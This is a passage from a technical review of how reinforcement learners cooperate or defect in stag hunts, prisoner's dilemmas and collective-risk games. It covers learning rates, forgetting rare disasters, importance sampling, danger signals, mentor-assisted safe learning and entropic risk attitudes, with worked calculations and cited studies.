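from cooperation to defection: exp{ −(B/α) [(R − T) / (T − P)]² }

where α is the learning rate. The top of each fraction is how much better the current action is, which luck has to overcome. The bottom is how much the payoff of the other action varies. An agent tries that action only rarely, so most of the noise comes from it. A defector's few attempts at cooperating bring either R or S, which are far apart, while a cooperator's few attempts at defecting bring T or P, which in a stag hunt are always closer together.

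In Geng and colleagues' example, R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The squared fraction is 1/16 for leaving defection and 4 for leaving cooperation, so the exponent is 64 times larger for leaving cooperation. In their simulations, agents that started out defecting switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches, while those with larger batches kept defecting.

Over a long enough time, what matters is which equilibrium the learners leave less often. If mutual cooperation is risk-dominant, they leave defection more readily than cooperation and so spend most of their time cooperating. Risk dominance is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary. The exact condition in this limit is

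(R − T)(R − S) > (P − S)(T − P)

For the two airlines, using the expected losses in the payoff table, the left side is 5 × 200 = 1,000 and the right side is 15 × 180 = 2,700, so noise would favour joint skipping. Noise would favour screening only if screening cost less than about 90.5 instead of 95, whereas screening is risk-dominant only below 90. Noise does not promote cooperation in itself. It helped in Geng and colleagues' example because the payoffs already favoured cooperation.

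The derivation also assumes that both players follow the same estimates, so they switch together. Two airlines learning separately would each have to get lucky at about the same time, or the first to start screening would be punished for it, so escapes should be rarer than the formula implies. The formula also assumes batches large enough to contain many tries of the rarer action, and escapes are extremely rare with such batches anyway. It is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its speed.

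### Isolated patches of cooperation

In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) trained pairs of neural networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, also without a disaster, over a grid of learning rates and discount factors. They used two standard algorithms: a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table of estimates, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. They did not find the broad range of settings that produce cooperation that a designer might expect after reading only Barfuss and Meylahn.

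When agents could see the whole history of a 100-round game, the DQN pairs learned to defect almost everywhere on the grid, and the PPO pairs defected most of the time. Ending the games at a random round made no difference, although it removes the theoretical argument that players who know the last round should defect throughout. Shortening the agents' view of the past increased cooperation at a few points on the grid. PPO agents that saw only the previous round learned to cooperate at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9. At the next learning rate on the grid, 0.00001, one agent learned to copy its opponent's last move (tit-for-tat) and the other learned to defect, so both mostly defected. DQN agents that saw five rounds became moderately cooperative near a learning rate of 0.00005 and a discount factor of 0.8.

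The payoffs may explain much of the difference from Barfuss and Meylahn's results. Barnett and Burden used 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects once gets 5 and then 1, instead of 3 in both rounds. It gains 2 now and loses 2 a round later, so defecting is better at every discount factor below 1. Win-stay, lose-shift, the one strategy that supports lasting cooperation with a memory of one round, is therefore never stable in their game, while grim trigger can be stable but is fragile.

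Training was also shorter, at 100,000 rounds for the DQN pairs and 400,000 for the PPO pairs. Barnett and Burden describe no repeated runs with the same settings. Since Barfuss and Meylahn's learners could reach different equilibria with identical settings, some of the oases, and some of the desert between them, could be due to chance in a single run.

However, sharp boundaries appeared even when only one agent was learning. Barnett and Burden trained agents against a fixed opponent that played tit-for-tat until a random round and defected from then on. The PPO agent that came closest to tit-for-tat had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's behaviour did not resemble tit-for-tat at all.

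They then trained pairs of such agents together. DQN agents that had learned to cooperate by practising against plain tit-for-tat switched to constant defection almost as soon as they met each other. PPO agents that had practised against the opponent that turns to defection ended up cooperating in about 90% of the situations tested. By then they no longer played much like tit-for-tat, so a defector might have been able to exploit them.

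### Cooperation that does not last

Long runs do not always favour cooperation. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma with Barnett and Burden's payoffs but have no memory of earlier moves. Such agents cannot reward or punish each other, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. In one run with a discount factor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, one agent began by cooperating 90% of the time and the other 70%. They soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and the agents eventually began oscillating and never stopped.

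This happens because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. The agents in this study choose between actions according to the difference in their estimates, and each point of difference multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued action by e, or about 2.7. Steady mutual cooperation gives a reward of 3 per step, which is worth 15 at a discount factor of 0.8. If an agent's estimate for defecting is still near zero, it will defect about once in three million steps. Each try moves the estimate only 1% of the way toward the newly observed value, so the agent takes millions of steps to learn that defecting gives a higher reward.

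This also makes patience look more useful than it is. An action here has no effect on later rewards, so the discount factor should not matter. But at γ = 0 the same mutual cooperation is worth only 3, and the agent tries defecting about once in 21 steps and soon discovers its advantage. At γ = 0.97, Goll and colleagues found that cooperation that only appeared stable could outlast any feasible simulation.

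Earlier equations captured none of this because they assumed that agents update every action's estimate at every step. This assumption fits agents that learn from large batches, but not ordinary Q-learning. Under the older equations, agents in this game settle within a few hundred steps, each cooperating about 23% of the time. Real Q-learners have the same resting point, but they do not stay there when the discount factor is above about 0.75.

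Geng and colleagues found a related illusion in a one-shot game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. If two identical learners start with optimistic estimates and explore little, their estimates of the two actions' values become equal, and they keep cooperating more than half the time even though defecting is always better. The effect disappears when the exploration rate exceeds 1 − √(1/2), or about 29%.

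These results cast doubt on the most favourable finding for fast learners. In Mintz and Fu (2024), *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, five memoryless Q-learners play a public goods game without a disaster, in which a player who contributes 1 gets 0.9 back from that contribution. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, they contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds. If their estimates matched the true average payoffs, their rule for choosing actions would make them contribute only about 45% of the time. Five hundred rounds are too few to tell whether the extra cooperation is temporary or whether fast learners can sustain it because of fluctuations that averages leave out.

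The cooperation Barfuss and Meylahn found is different because the agents play win-stay, lose-shift, which is an equilibrium. An agent that explores more thoroughly will only confirm that it should keep cooperating.

### Does slower learning help?

Two studies from August 2026 reach different answers, although both have Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. Neither includes a disaster. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of cooperation*, agents also have reputations, which rise when they cooperate and fall when they defect. The better the reputations around an agent, the more its neighbours' payoffs count towards its reward relative to its own. Cooperation emerged only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Zhao and colleagues explain that fast learners overwrite their earlier experience and settle too soon on actions that bring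 short-term rewards.

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) left out reputation and varied the number of neighbours from one to 12. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours cooperated and kept a separate pair of estimates for each possible number. Cooperation was most common with about three neighbours. Raising the learning rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones.

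The number of situations an agent has to learn about explains the reversal. With three neighbours there are four situations, and each comes up often enough for a slow learner to form good estimates. With 12 neighbours there are 13, and those in which most neighbours cooperate hardly ever occur. Even after two million rounds, slow learners had not worked out what to do in them. Agents with 12 neighbours switched between cooperating and defecting in 14% of rounds, far more often than the 1% exploration rate could explain. A fast learner can at least learn something from the few times it encounters these rare situations.

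| Study | What an agent can see | Effect of a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barfuss and Meylahn | both actions in the last round | fewer starting points lead to cooperation, but agents get there sooner |
| Zhao and colleagues | how many cooperate nearby, itself included | less cooperation |
| Ku and colleagues, few neighbours | how many neighbours cooperate | less cooperation |
| Ku and colleagues, many neighbours | how many neighbours cooperate | more cooperation |
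| Mintz and Fu | nothing | more cooperation after 500 rounds |

Slow learning therefore helps when agents can see enough to reward cooperation and have enough time to learn what each situation calls for. It does harm when experiences are scarce. Even in favourable conditions, a slow learner that starts out defecting takes longer to escape, although one with a random start is more likely to move towards cooperation. In the formulas for the stag hunt, the batch size B and the learning rate α appear only as the ratio B/α, so halving the learning rate makes an escape from defection as unlikely as doubling the batch size would.

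More memory is not always better either. Agents need to remember one round to play win-stay, lose-shift, and without any memory they cannot sustain cooperation. But every additional round or neighbour they keep track of increases the number of situations they must learn about. This may be why Barnett and Burden's agents did worst when they could see the entire history, although the results with one and five rounds were too uneven to be sure.

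### Agents that learn at different speeds

All of these simulations give every agent the same learning rate. The averaged learning rule from the collapse model shows what might happen in a stag hunt if the rates differ. Suppose airline 1 starts by screening 90% of the time and airline 2 only 50%, and each should screen if the other screens more than 75% of the time. Airline 1 then has reason to screen less and airline 2 to screen more, and the outcome depends on which crosses 75% first.

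With small learning steps, one can solve this race exactly. For each airline, take

F(x) = −0.75 ln x − 0.25 ln(1 − x)

where x is its starting probability of screening, subtract the value of F at 0.75, and divide by its learning rate. The airline with the larger result gets its way. The differences are 0.092 for airline 1 and 0.131 for airline 2, so if they learn at the same speed, both end up skipping. If airline 1 learns less than about 71% as fast as airline 2, both end up screening. A slow learner is in effect more committed, whichever action it favours. Slow cooperators can bring fast defectors round, but slow defectors can also drag fast cooperators down.

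The only simulations here in which agents learn at different rates concern where to move, not whether to cooperate. In Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, 448 cooperators produce a resource and 192 defectors only consume it. Agents cannot change type, but they learn where to move on a ring of 64 places, and crowding harms everyone. Total welfare was 2,199 when all agents moved at random and 1,977 when both types learned at a rate of 0.05. When Zhang and Zhao cut the defectors' rate to a quarter of that, welfare fell to 1,599, the lowest of the main cases. When they instead made the cooperators learn four times as fast, welfare was 1,783.

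The losses came almost entirely from crowding. Cooperators learned to gather where the resource was richest, which barely changed the population's total consumption. Penalizing agents during training for crowding others recovered much of the loss. Fast cooperators paired with slow defectors are also the bad combination in the stag hunt, but for a different reason. The simulation is not evidence that defectors would win over cooperators who were free to change.

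### Games in which the world can degrade

None of the simulations described so far in this section includes a catastrophe. Two sets of games by Geng and colleagues come closer because they include a degraded state, though the world can recover from it. No study here has agents learn about a permanent disaster.

The first set comes from the same paper as the stag hunt. Two agents can each pay 1 to give the other a benefit, which is 5 in a productive state and 2 in a degraded one. If either defects, the world is degraded in the next round. If both cooperate, it is productive. Cooperating in both states is stable when

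γ > 1 / (5 − 2)

or one third. Cooperating only in the productive state is stable above one fifth, but has the weakness of grim trigger, because after one accident both agents defect and the world stays degraded. Agents that began as defectors, updated after batches of 64 samples and gradually explored less learned to cooperate in both states. This degraded state is mild, though. Two cooperators still earn 1 each in it and leave it after one round.

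Geng and colleagues also placed 105 agents in a network of overlapping groups, each with its own productive and degraded states. With the parameter values the researchers used, full cooperation was stable in groups of up to four. In groups of three, agents that belonged to fewer groups learned to cooperate sooner. These agents collected fewer samples between updates, which fits the finding that small batches speed up the escape from defection.

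*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a harsher case. The cost and benefit of cooperating are again 1 and 5, and any defection again degrades the world. But now both agents get nothing in the degraded state, and their actions cannot shorten it. It ends with a probability of 5% per step, so it lasts 20 steps on average. An agent facing a constant defector cannot prevent the collapse, so it would waste its contribution by cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium without exploration, however patient the agents are.

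Exploration can remove it. The agents in this model settle where the odds of cooperating in the prosperous state equal exp[(Q_C − Q_D)/η], where η sets how much they explore. Solving this for γ = 0.9, with both agents behaving alike, gives the following resting points.

| Exploration strength η | How often each agent can end up cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13%, or almost always |
| 1.5 | almost always |
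| 3 | 52%, or almost always |
| 5.5 | 51% |

About half of the starting points lead to cooperation at η = 0.5, and all of them do at η = 1.5. As in the collapse model, an exploring defector occasionally contributes, which gives its partner more reason to contribute.

By this calculation, agents no longer settle on defection when η is above about 0.9. Above about 2, they can also settle into choosing almost at random, and above about 4.7 this is the only outcome. Agents choosing this way each defect about half the time, so the prosperous state usually ends after a single step.

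## Disasters that are rare or can happen only once

When both agents defect in Barfuss's model, the prosperous state lasts five steps on average, so a learner experiences many collapses and can weigh them against the gains from defecting. A learner has far less to learn from when a disaster happens once in a hundred steps, or only once ever.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of −0.5, or a risky one, which gives −100 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. The risky action gives −1 on average, so the safe one is better. In a shared catastrophe, the risky action could be refusing to contribute while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. For simplicity, the agent considers only immediate rewards. Its learning rate is α.

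### Forgetting a disaster

Suppose first that at every step the agent sees the payoff the risky action would have given, whichever action it takes. At α = 0.1, one disaster pushes its estimate of the risky action's value from near zero to −10. Each step without a disaster then shrinks the estimate by a tenth, and after about 28 such steps it is back at −0.5, where the risky action looks as good as the safe one. Disasters come every 100 steps on average, so the estimate has usually recovered well before the next one.

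With a smaller learning rate α, an agent averages over more experience. The results of the risky action have a standard deviation of 9.95, and the estimate's standard deviation is 9.95 × √(α/(2 − α)).

| Learning rate | Estimate after one disaster, starting from 0 | Standard deviation of the estimate | How often the risky action looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 2.3 | 75% of steps |
| 0.01 | −1 | 0.7 | 28% of steps |
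| 0.001 | −0.1 | 0.22 | under 1% of steps |

With a learning rate of α = 0.001, the estimate slowly approaches its true value of −1 and then stays near it. An agent whose estimate starts at zero needs at least six disasters, and typically about 700 steps, before it prefers the safe action. This learning rate is therefore no use to a group that can't survive six disasters.

An agent could instead lower its learning rate over time, so that its estimate becomes a plain average of everything it has seen. That works if the odds never change. But with several learners, the odds depend on what the others currently do, and an agent that weights all its experience equally will be slow to detect that they have stopped contributing. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) describes the opposite problem, in which an agent whose learning rate doesn't shrink stops expecting an outcome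 it hasn't seen for a long time.

### How people treat rare losses

People also tend to neglect a rare loss when they learn about it from experience. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), students chose repeatedly between two doors on a screen. They always lost 4 points with one door. With the other, they lost 40 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was the same. In the second half of the experiment, the students chose the risky door 79.1% of the time. They saw the results of both doors after every choice, so they had plenty of evidence about each.

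A simple model, in which people recall three past results at random and pick the door with the better average, gives nearly the same figure. They take the risk whenever none of the three is the loss, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³), or 97% of the time if the chance of a loss is 1%. A sample of three fitted Mason and colleagues' data best, although they also had to make extreme results slightly easier to recall. The size of a loss did make people more careful. When the rare bad result was only a missed gain, and not the worst result in the experiment, they took the risk 91.3% of the time.

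People choose differently when they are told the odds than when they learn them from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the sure loss, while most of those who learn them by trying both options take the gamble. Across many experiments comparing a safe option with a risky one, the gap in choices between the two groups averages about 19 percentage points.

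The collective-risk experiments told players the probability of disaster, so they may make people look more careful than they would be if they had to discover it, as simulated learners in the same games usually do. Hertwig and Wulff report, however, that when people have both a description of a risk and their own experience, the experience often outweighs the description, and a long run of safe experience can make a correct warning look mistaken.

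### The hot stove effect

In the example, the agent forgot the disaster because it kept observing safe results from the risky action. An ordinary Q-learner observes only the results of the action it takes. Suppose it has an exploration rate of 1%, so that after a disaster it tries the risky action about once in 200 steps. At α = 0.1, it needs 29 safe tries to forget the disaster, which take nearly 6,000 steps. The risky action then looks better less than 2% of the time, compared with 75% before, but only because the agent rarely collects the safe results that would mislead it.

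The same habit does harm when the risky action is the better one. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of −2 instead of −0.5. One disaster still lowers the estimate for the risky action to −10, and the agent needs 16 tries of that action without a disaster, or about 3,200 steps, before it prefers it again. The next disaster comes about 100 steps later on average, so the agent prefers the better action only about 3% of the time.

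Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. A learner that repeats what has worked corrects its overestimates, because it keeps trying those actions, but not its underestimates, because it avoids them. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens this bias but also makes learners stay longer with bad actions. In the example, at α = 0.01, one disaster lowers the estimate only to −1, which isn't enough to put the agent off an action worth taking.

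*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that learners underestimate an action on average even if they only try it less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. In one example, the action's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. Its final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. The bias also appears with a fixed learning rate, as in Q-learning. Even with ideal Bayesian updating, most learners end up too pessimistic when the payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, although their errors cancel out across the whole population.

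Some agents in a population can forget rare disasters while others overreact to them. Suppose many agents each try the original risky action ten times, stop permanently if they have had a disaster, and otherwise go on to 50 tries. About 61% never see a disaster and conclude that the action is harmless. Nearly 10% have one in the first ten tries and put the average loss at 10 or more. The average estimate across all agents is 1.72, above the true figure of 1. But in a game where one or two refusals can cause disaster for the whole group, the majority who see no danger matter more than the average estimate.

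A shared disaster hurts contributors as much as refusers, so an agent that contributed while the others refused may wrongly learn to avoid contributing. Merhej and colleagues' high-risk agents faced this pressure, but their learning rule made them retry actions they had neglected. An agent that rarely explores could avoid contributing for thousands of steps.

Watching others can help learners overcome a bias against variable options that pay more on average. Toyokawa and colleagues (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated agents choosing between a sure payoff of 1 and a variable one that averaged 1.5. Agents learning alone came to prefer the sure payoff when α(β + 1) exceeded 2, where α is the learning rate and β is how strongly they favour the option with the higher estimated payoff. At α = 0.5, this happens when β is above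 3. When agents partly copied what others chose, without seeing what they earned, they kept trying the variable option and many recovered from the bias. Strong conformity helped less and in some settings made the bias worse. Experiments with 585 people matched the predictions. However, these agents' choices didn't affect each other's payoffs, as they would in a collective-risk game, where copying can just as easily spread refusal to contribute.

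When a risk is hard to avoid, the caution that follows a bad experience fades. Hertwig and Wulff describe young drivers who drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe crash. Their risky driving increased again in the third month, though not to its earlier level. They had to keep driving, so they kept having safe trips.

### Practising disasters in a simulator

Designers can use a simulator to expose agents to a rare disaster more often than it really happens. With importance sampling, the agent then multiplies each result by a weight, which is the result's real probability divided by its simulated probability. Suppose the simulator makes the 1% disaster happen half the time. Each disaster gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each safe result a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. After weighting, the agent sees a loss of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average loss is still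 1, but the standard deviation falls from 9.95 to 1. An agent with α = 0.1 now gets an estimate about as steady as α = 0.001 gave without importance sampling, in a hundredth of the time.

Frank, Mannor and Precup, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied how agents can learn when significant events are rare, which makes ordinary methods slow and erratic. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, built a version of Q-learning for computer networks in which servers occasionally fail. The agent decides where to run a user's service and whether to keep a backup elsewhere. The simulator produces failures in proportion to how much they contribute to total costs, and Siew and colleagues prove that the weighted estimates converge to the correct ones. When failures return to their usual rate, the trained agent keeps costs lower during failures than ordinary Q-learning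 does.

The weights are only as accurate as the probability used to calculate them. If the designer puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the agent will learn a precise but wrong estimate that the risky action loses 0.1. Both studies also assume that the agent's actions don't affect whether the rare event happens. In a shared catastrophe they do, so the simulator would have to reproduce how the danger depends on everyone's behaviour.

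*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) describes how to find good inflated rates automatically by searching for a simulated world in which the estimate varies as little as possible. In the example, that would be a world where the disaster always happens and has a weight of 0.01, so every result is exactly −1. The method only estimates how dangerous an existing policy is, so a designer would still have to find a safer one.

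### Learned danger signals

Neural networks can also forget a disaster because training on some states can change their estimates for others, including states the agent no longer visits. A table keeps its entries for those states. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it walks off the top. A deep Q-network quickly learned to stop in time. Deaths then disappeared from its recent experience, and it eventually went back to always walking uphill. A larger penalty for dying doesn't solve this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

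Their remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came just before a catastrophe, and it never discards the dangerous ones. The agent's reward is reduced by the predicted probability of danger times a constant λ. In the hill game, every agent with this penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. If the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε, so the loss is small when the best policy rarely enters the danger zone.

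The warning has to come early enough for the agent to avoid the disaster. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some agents kept failing because the warning came only five moves ahead, when the pole was already certain to fall. Extending it to 20 moves ahead helped. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents that received the warning scored higher but died about as often as before, perhaps because they learned to accept deaths in exchange for points.

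Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built a fear-like signal for deadly states that give the agent no feedback. They varied the threshold at which the signal switches on and produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. An overactive signal resembles a permanent hot stove effect, with the agent avoiding safe states.

Lipton and colleagues' agents still had to die several times before their danger signal worked, and the designers had to label which states were catastrophes. Neither study involves a group of agents. To warn of a shared disaster, the signal would have to detect when too few others are contributing, and it could make only its own agent more careful.

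### When the world can end

Barfuss's framework, like much of the theory of learning dynamics, excludes absorbing states such as extinction. A small change to the collapse model illustrates what this leaves out. The payoffs of the prosperous state stay the same (R = 1, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0), but after each step the world ends permanently with probability h, whatever the agents do, and all later rewards are zero.

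If the world ends with probability h at each step, it survives long enough for an agent to get a reward k steps ahead with probability (1 − h)^k. For an agent with discount factor γ, that reward is worth γ^k (1 − h)^k times as much as the same reward now, as if the discount factor were γ(1 − h). A higher h therefore makes agents act as if they were less patient.

Reciprocity is weaker when a catastrophe could end the game. Suppose two agents play grim trigger, so one defection ends their cooperation for good. If defecting gains an agent 2 now and loses it 1 at every later step, cooperation lasts only if γ(1 − h) is at least 2/3, where γ is the discount factor and h is the chance of catastrophe per step. With γ = 0.7, a 5% hazard is enough to make cooperation fail, because γ(1 − h) falls to 0.665.

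A hazard that defection causes has the opposite effect. Let each defector add d to the probability that the world ends, and suppose the agents have no memory, so they can't retaliate. If both otherwise cooperate, the future is worth V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)) after a step the world survives. Defecting once gains 2 and costs γdV on average, so cooperation is an equilibrium when

γ ≥ 2 / [2(1 − h) + d]

The next table takes d as 10 percentage points.

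| Background hazard per step | Reciprocity works above | Fear of ending the world works above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ = 0.667 | γ = 0.952 |
| 1% | γ = 0.673 | γ = 0.962 |
| 3% | γ = 0.687 | γ = 0.980 |
| 5% or more | γ = 0.702 (at 5%) | never |

The hazard from defection can keep these memoryless agents cooperating only if d is more than twice the background hazard. If the world is likely to end soon anyway, an agent has little reason to give anything up to protect it.

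Two defectors earn nothing in this game, so they lose nothing when it ends, and mutual defection is also always an equilibrium. That changes if the modeller gives each agent a final loss K when the world ends, though the modeller cannot work out the right value of K from the agents' experience. With γ = 0.9 and no background hazard, cooperation becomes an equilibrium when K is at least 11, and defection stops being one when K is above 56.

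These conditions apply to agents that know the hazard. An agent learning within a single world can't discover it, because the agent doesn't survive the catastrophe to update its estimates. As long as the world survives, a Q-learner adds the full discounted value of the next state at every update. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% background hazard, it learns to value steady cooperation at about 100, although the correct value is about 50. If defection causes the hazard, the agent observes only the extra 2 it earns by defecting, so it learns to defect however patient it is.

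Heino, Proverbio and colleagues (2024), in *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty*, make the same point about public debate. People may dismiss a danger because it has never happened, but if it had, they wouldn't be alive to discuss it, so its absence from the record is weak evidence of safety.

### Asking for help

If an agent knows nothing about an untried action, no learning rule can guarantee that the agent will do well. The action might bring high rewards forever or ruin the agent forever, and the only way to find out is to try it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They note that most theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every error or knows enough at the start to stay safe. They instead assume that the agent can ask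 a mentor what to do.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts with an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe. The agent's score is its chance of surviving every step, calculated by multiplying together its chances of surviving each one. This standard is much stricter than the usual one, which only requires mistakes to become rare on average. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step looks nearly perfect on average but has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

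They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. The agent must also be able to tell how similar two situations are, and advice for one must be nearly as safe in a similar one. It can then follow what it has learned in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, its rate of asking and its extra risk relative to the mentor's both approach zero.

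The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek high rewards in a world where they can never leave some states. The guarantee can take effect very slowly. The bound on the total shortfall compared with the mentor grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls by only about half over a million steps.

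The agent also ends up no safer than its mentor, and if a catastrophe has never happened, the mentor can't have learned about it from experience either. Both proofs concern a single agent. In a shared catastrophe, an agent that always asks its mentor can still die because another agent failed to ask.

### Learning from many worlds

Simulated agents can learn from extinctions if they restart after each one, which is impossible in a single world. When a world ends, a Q-learner has no future value to add, so it updates towards the last reward alone. Averaged over many worlds, this multiplies the discount factor by 1 − h, as in the calculation above, and lowers the estimated value of defecting if defection makes extinction more frequent.

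Researchers already train agents this way on environmental problems. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained a deep Q-learner on simplified models of the climate and the economy. The agent could tax carbon, subsidise renewable energy or do both, and it found policies that kept atmospheric carbon and economic output within set limits. The timing of the measures was crucial. But the agent was the only decision-maker, so it never had to get others to contribute.

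Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an agent to set fishing quotas in a simulator that restarts after each run. Over 100 test runs, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically best policy. Its quotas differed most from the best ones when fish stocks were large, which rarely happened in the simulations. An agent trained on many simulated worlds can likewise handle disasters poorly, and restarting won't help if the simulator almost never produces them.

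Agents also can't learn from the simulator about a danger that its designers left out, and training there can't correct the designers' guess about the odds. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations even after thorough training. If the agents keep learning in the real world, safe experience will start to erase what they learned from the simulated disasters. This would take about 28 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 if the agents saw the risky action's results at every step.

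## Attitudes to risk and the choice of equilibrium

Most of the learners described so far judge an action by its average reward. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad results, and a risk-seeking agent to good ones. Risk aversion can encourage or discourage contributing, because each member of a group faces two risks. The risk of disaster is a reason to contribute, while strategic risk, the risk that the agent gives something up and achieves nothing because the others refuse, is a reason to hold back.

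Studies of each risk fit this pattern. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models a game in which some agents pay to learn how likely the disaster is, and cooperate if the risk exceeds what they tolerate. Cooperation is higher when these agents tolerate little risk and the information costs little. In an experiment by Teyssier (2010), people contributed to a public good in turn. The first movers had to trust the others to follow, and those who were more risk-averse gave less.

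### How caution moves the threshold

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies a stag hunt with a large penalty for cooperating alone. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | −5 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability x, hunting stag yields 10x − 5 on average. This is more than 2 only if x is above 0.7.

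A common way to model attitudes to risk is the entropic objective, which replaces the average of a reward r with

V = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θr)]

where E stands for the average. The agent is risk-averse if θ is positive and risk-seeking if it is negative. As θ approaches zero, V approaches the ordinary average. With a partner that hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag yields 3 on average, but an agent with θ = 0.2 values it at only 0.88 and prefers the hare.

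The same value results if we imagine an adversary that can make the partner less reliable, but must compensate the agent more the further it departs from the partner's real behaviour. In this example, the adversary lowers the agent's value most by cutting the partner's probability of hunting stag from 80% to 35%. The agent would then average −1.49, and the compensation of 2.37 raises this to 0.88. A larger θ reduces the compensation for a given departure. Under a worst-case objective there is no compensation, so the agent acts as if its partner will never hunt stag.

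With the entropic objective, the agent should hunt stag if x is above

(e^(5θ) − e^(−2θ)) / (e^(5θ) − e^(−5θ))

| θ | The partner must hunt stag with a probability above |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 22% |
| −0.2 | 48% |
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

### Caution about the disaster and caution about the partner

The stag hunt contains only strategic risk. The earlier two-agent game, in which each agent can contribute 10 and both must contribute to prevent a possible loss of 100, also contains the risk of disaster. If that risk is 15%, an agent that cares only about its average payoff should contribute if it thinks the other is more than 67% likely to do so. The next table shows how this threshold changes when the agent applies the entropic objective to the disaster, to its partner's choice, or to both. The values of θ are smaller because the payoffs are larger. An agent with θ = 0.03 would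 give up as much as 45 to avoid a 15% chance of losing 100.

| θ | Cautious about the disaster only | Cautious about the partner only | Cautious about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 68% | 46% |
| 0.03 | 22% | 72% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 81% | 63% |

An agent is more willing to contribute if it is cautious about the disaster and less willing if it is cautious about its partner. As its caution about both increases, the threshold for contributing first falls and then rises again. The rise occurs because an extremely cautious agent gives the most weight to contributing 10 and still losing 100, which it can avoid by not contributing.

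A designer can set an agent's caution about chance events in the environment separately from its caution about what other agents do. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of risk for each.

### Which outcome lasts

In the long run, the effect of risk attitudes depends on how many mistakes it takes to move a population out of each equilibrium. Mohammadi and colleagues model a large population whose members meet at random to play a game like the stag hunt. Members reconsider their actions one at a time, and each picks the action with the higher entropic value, except for rare mistakes.

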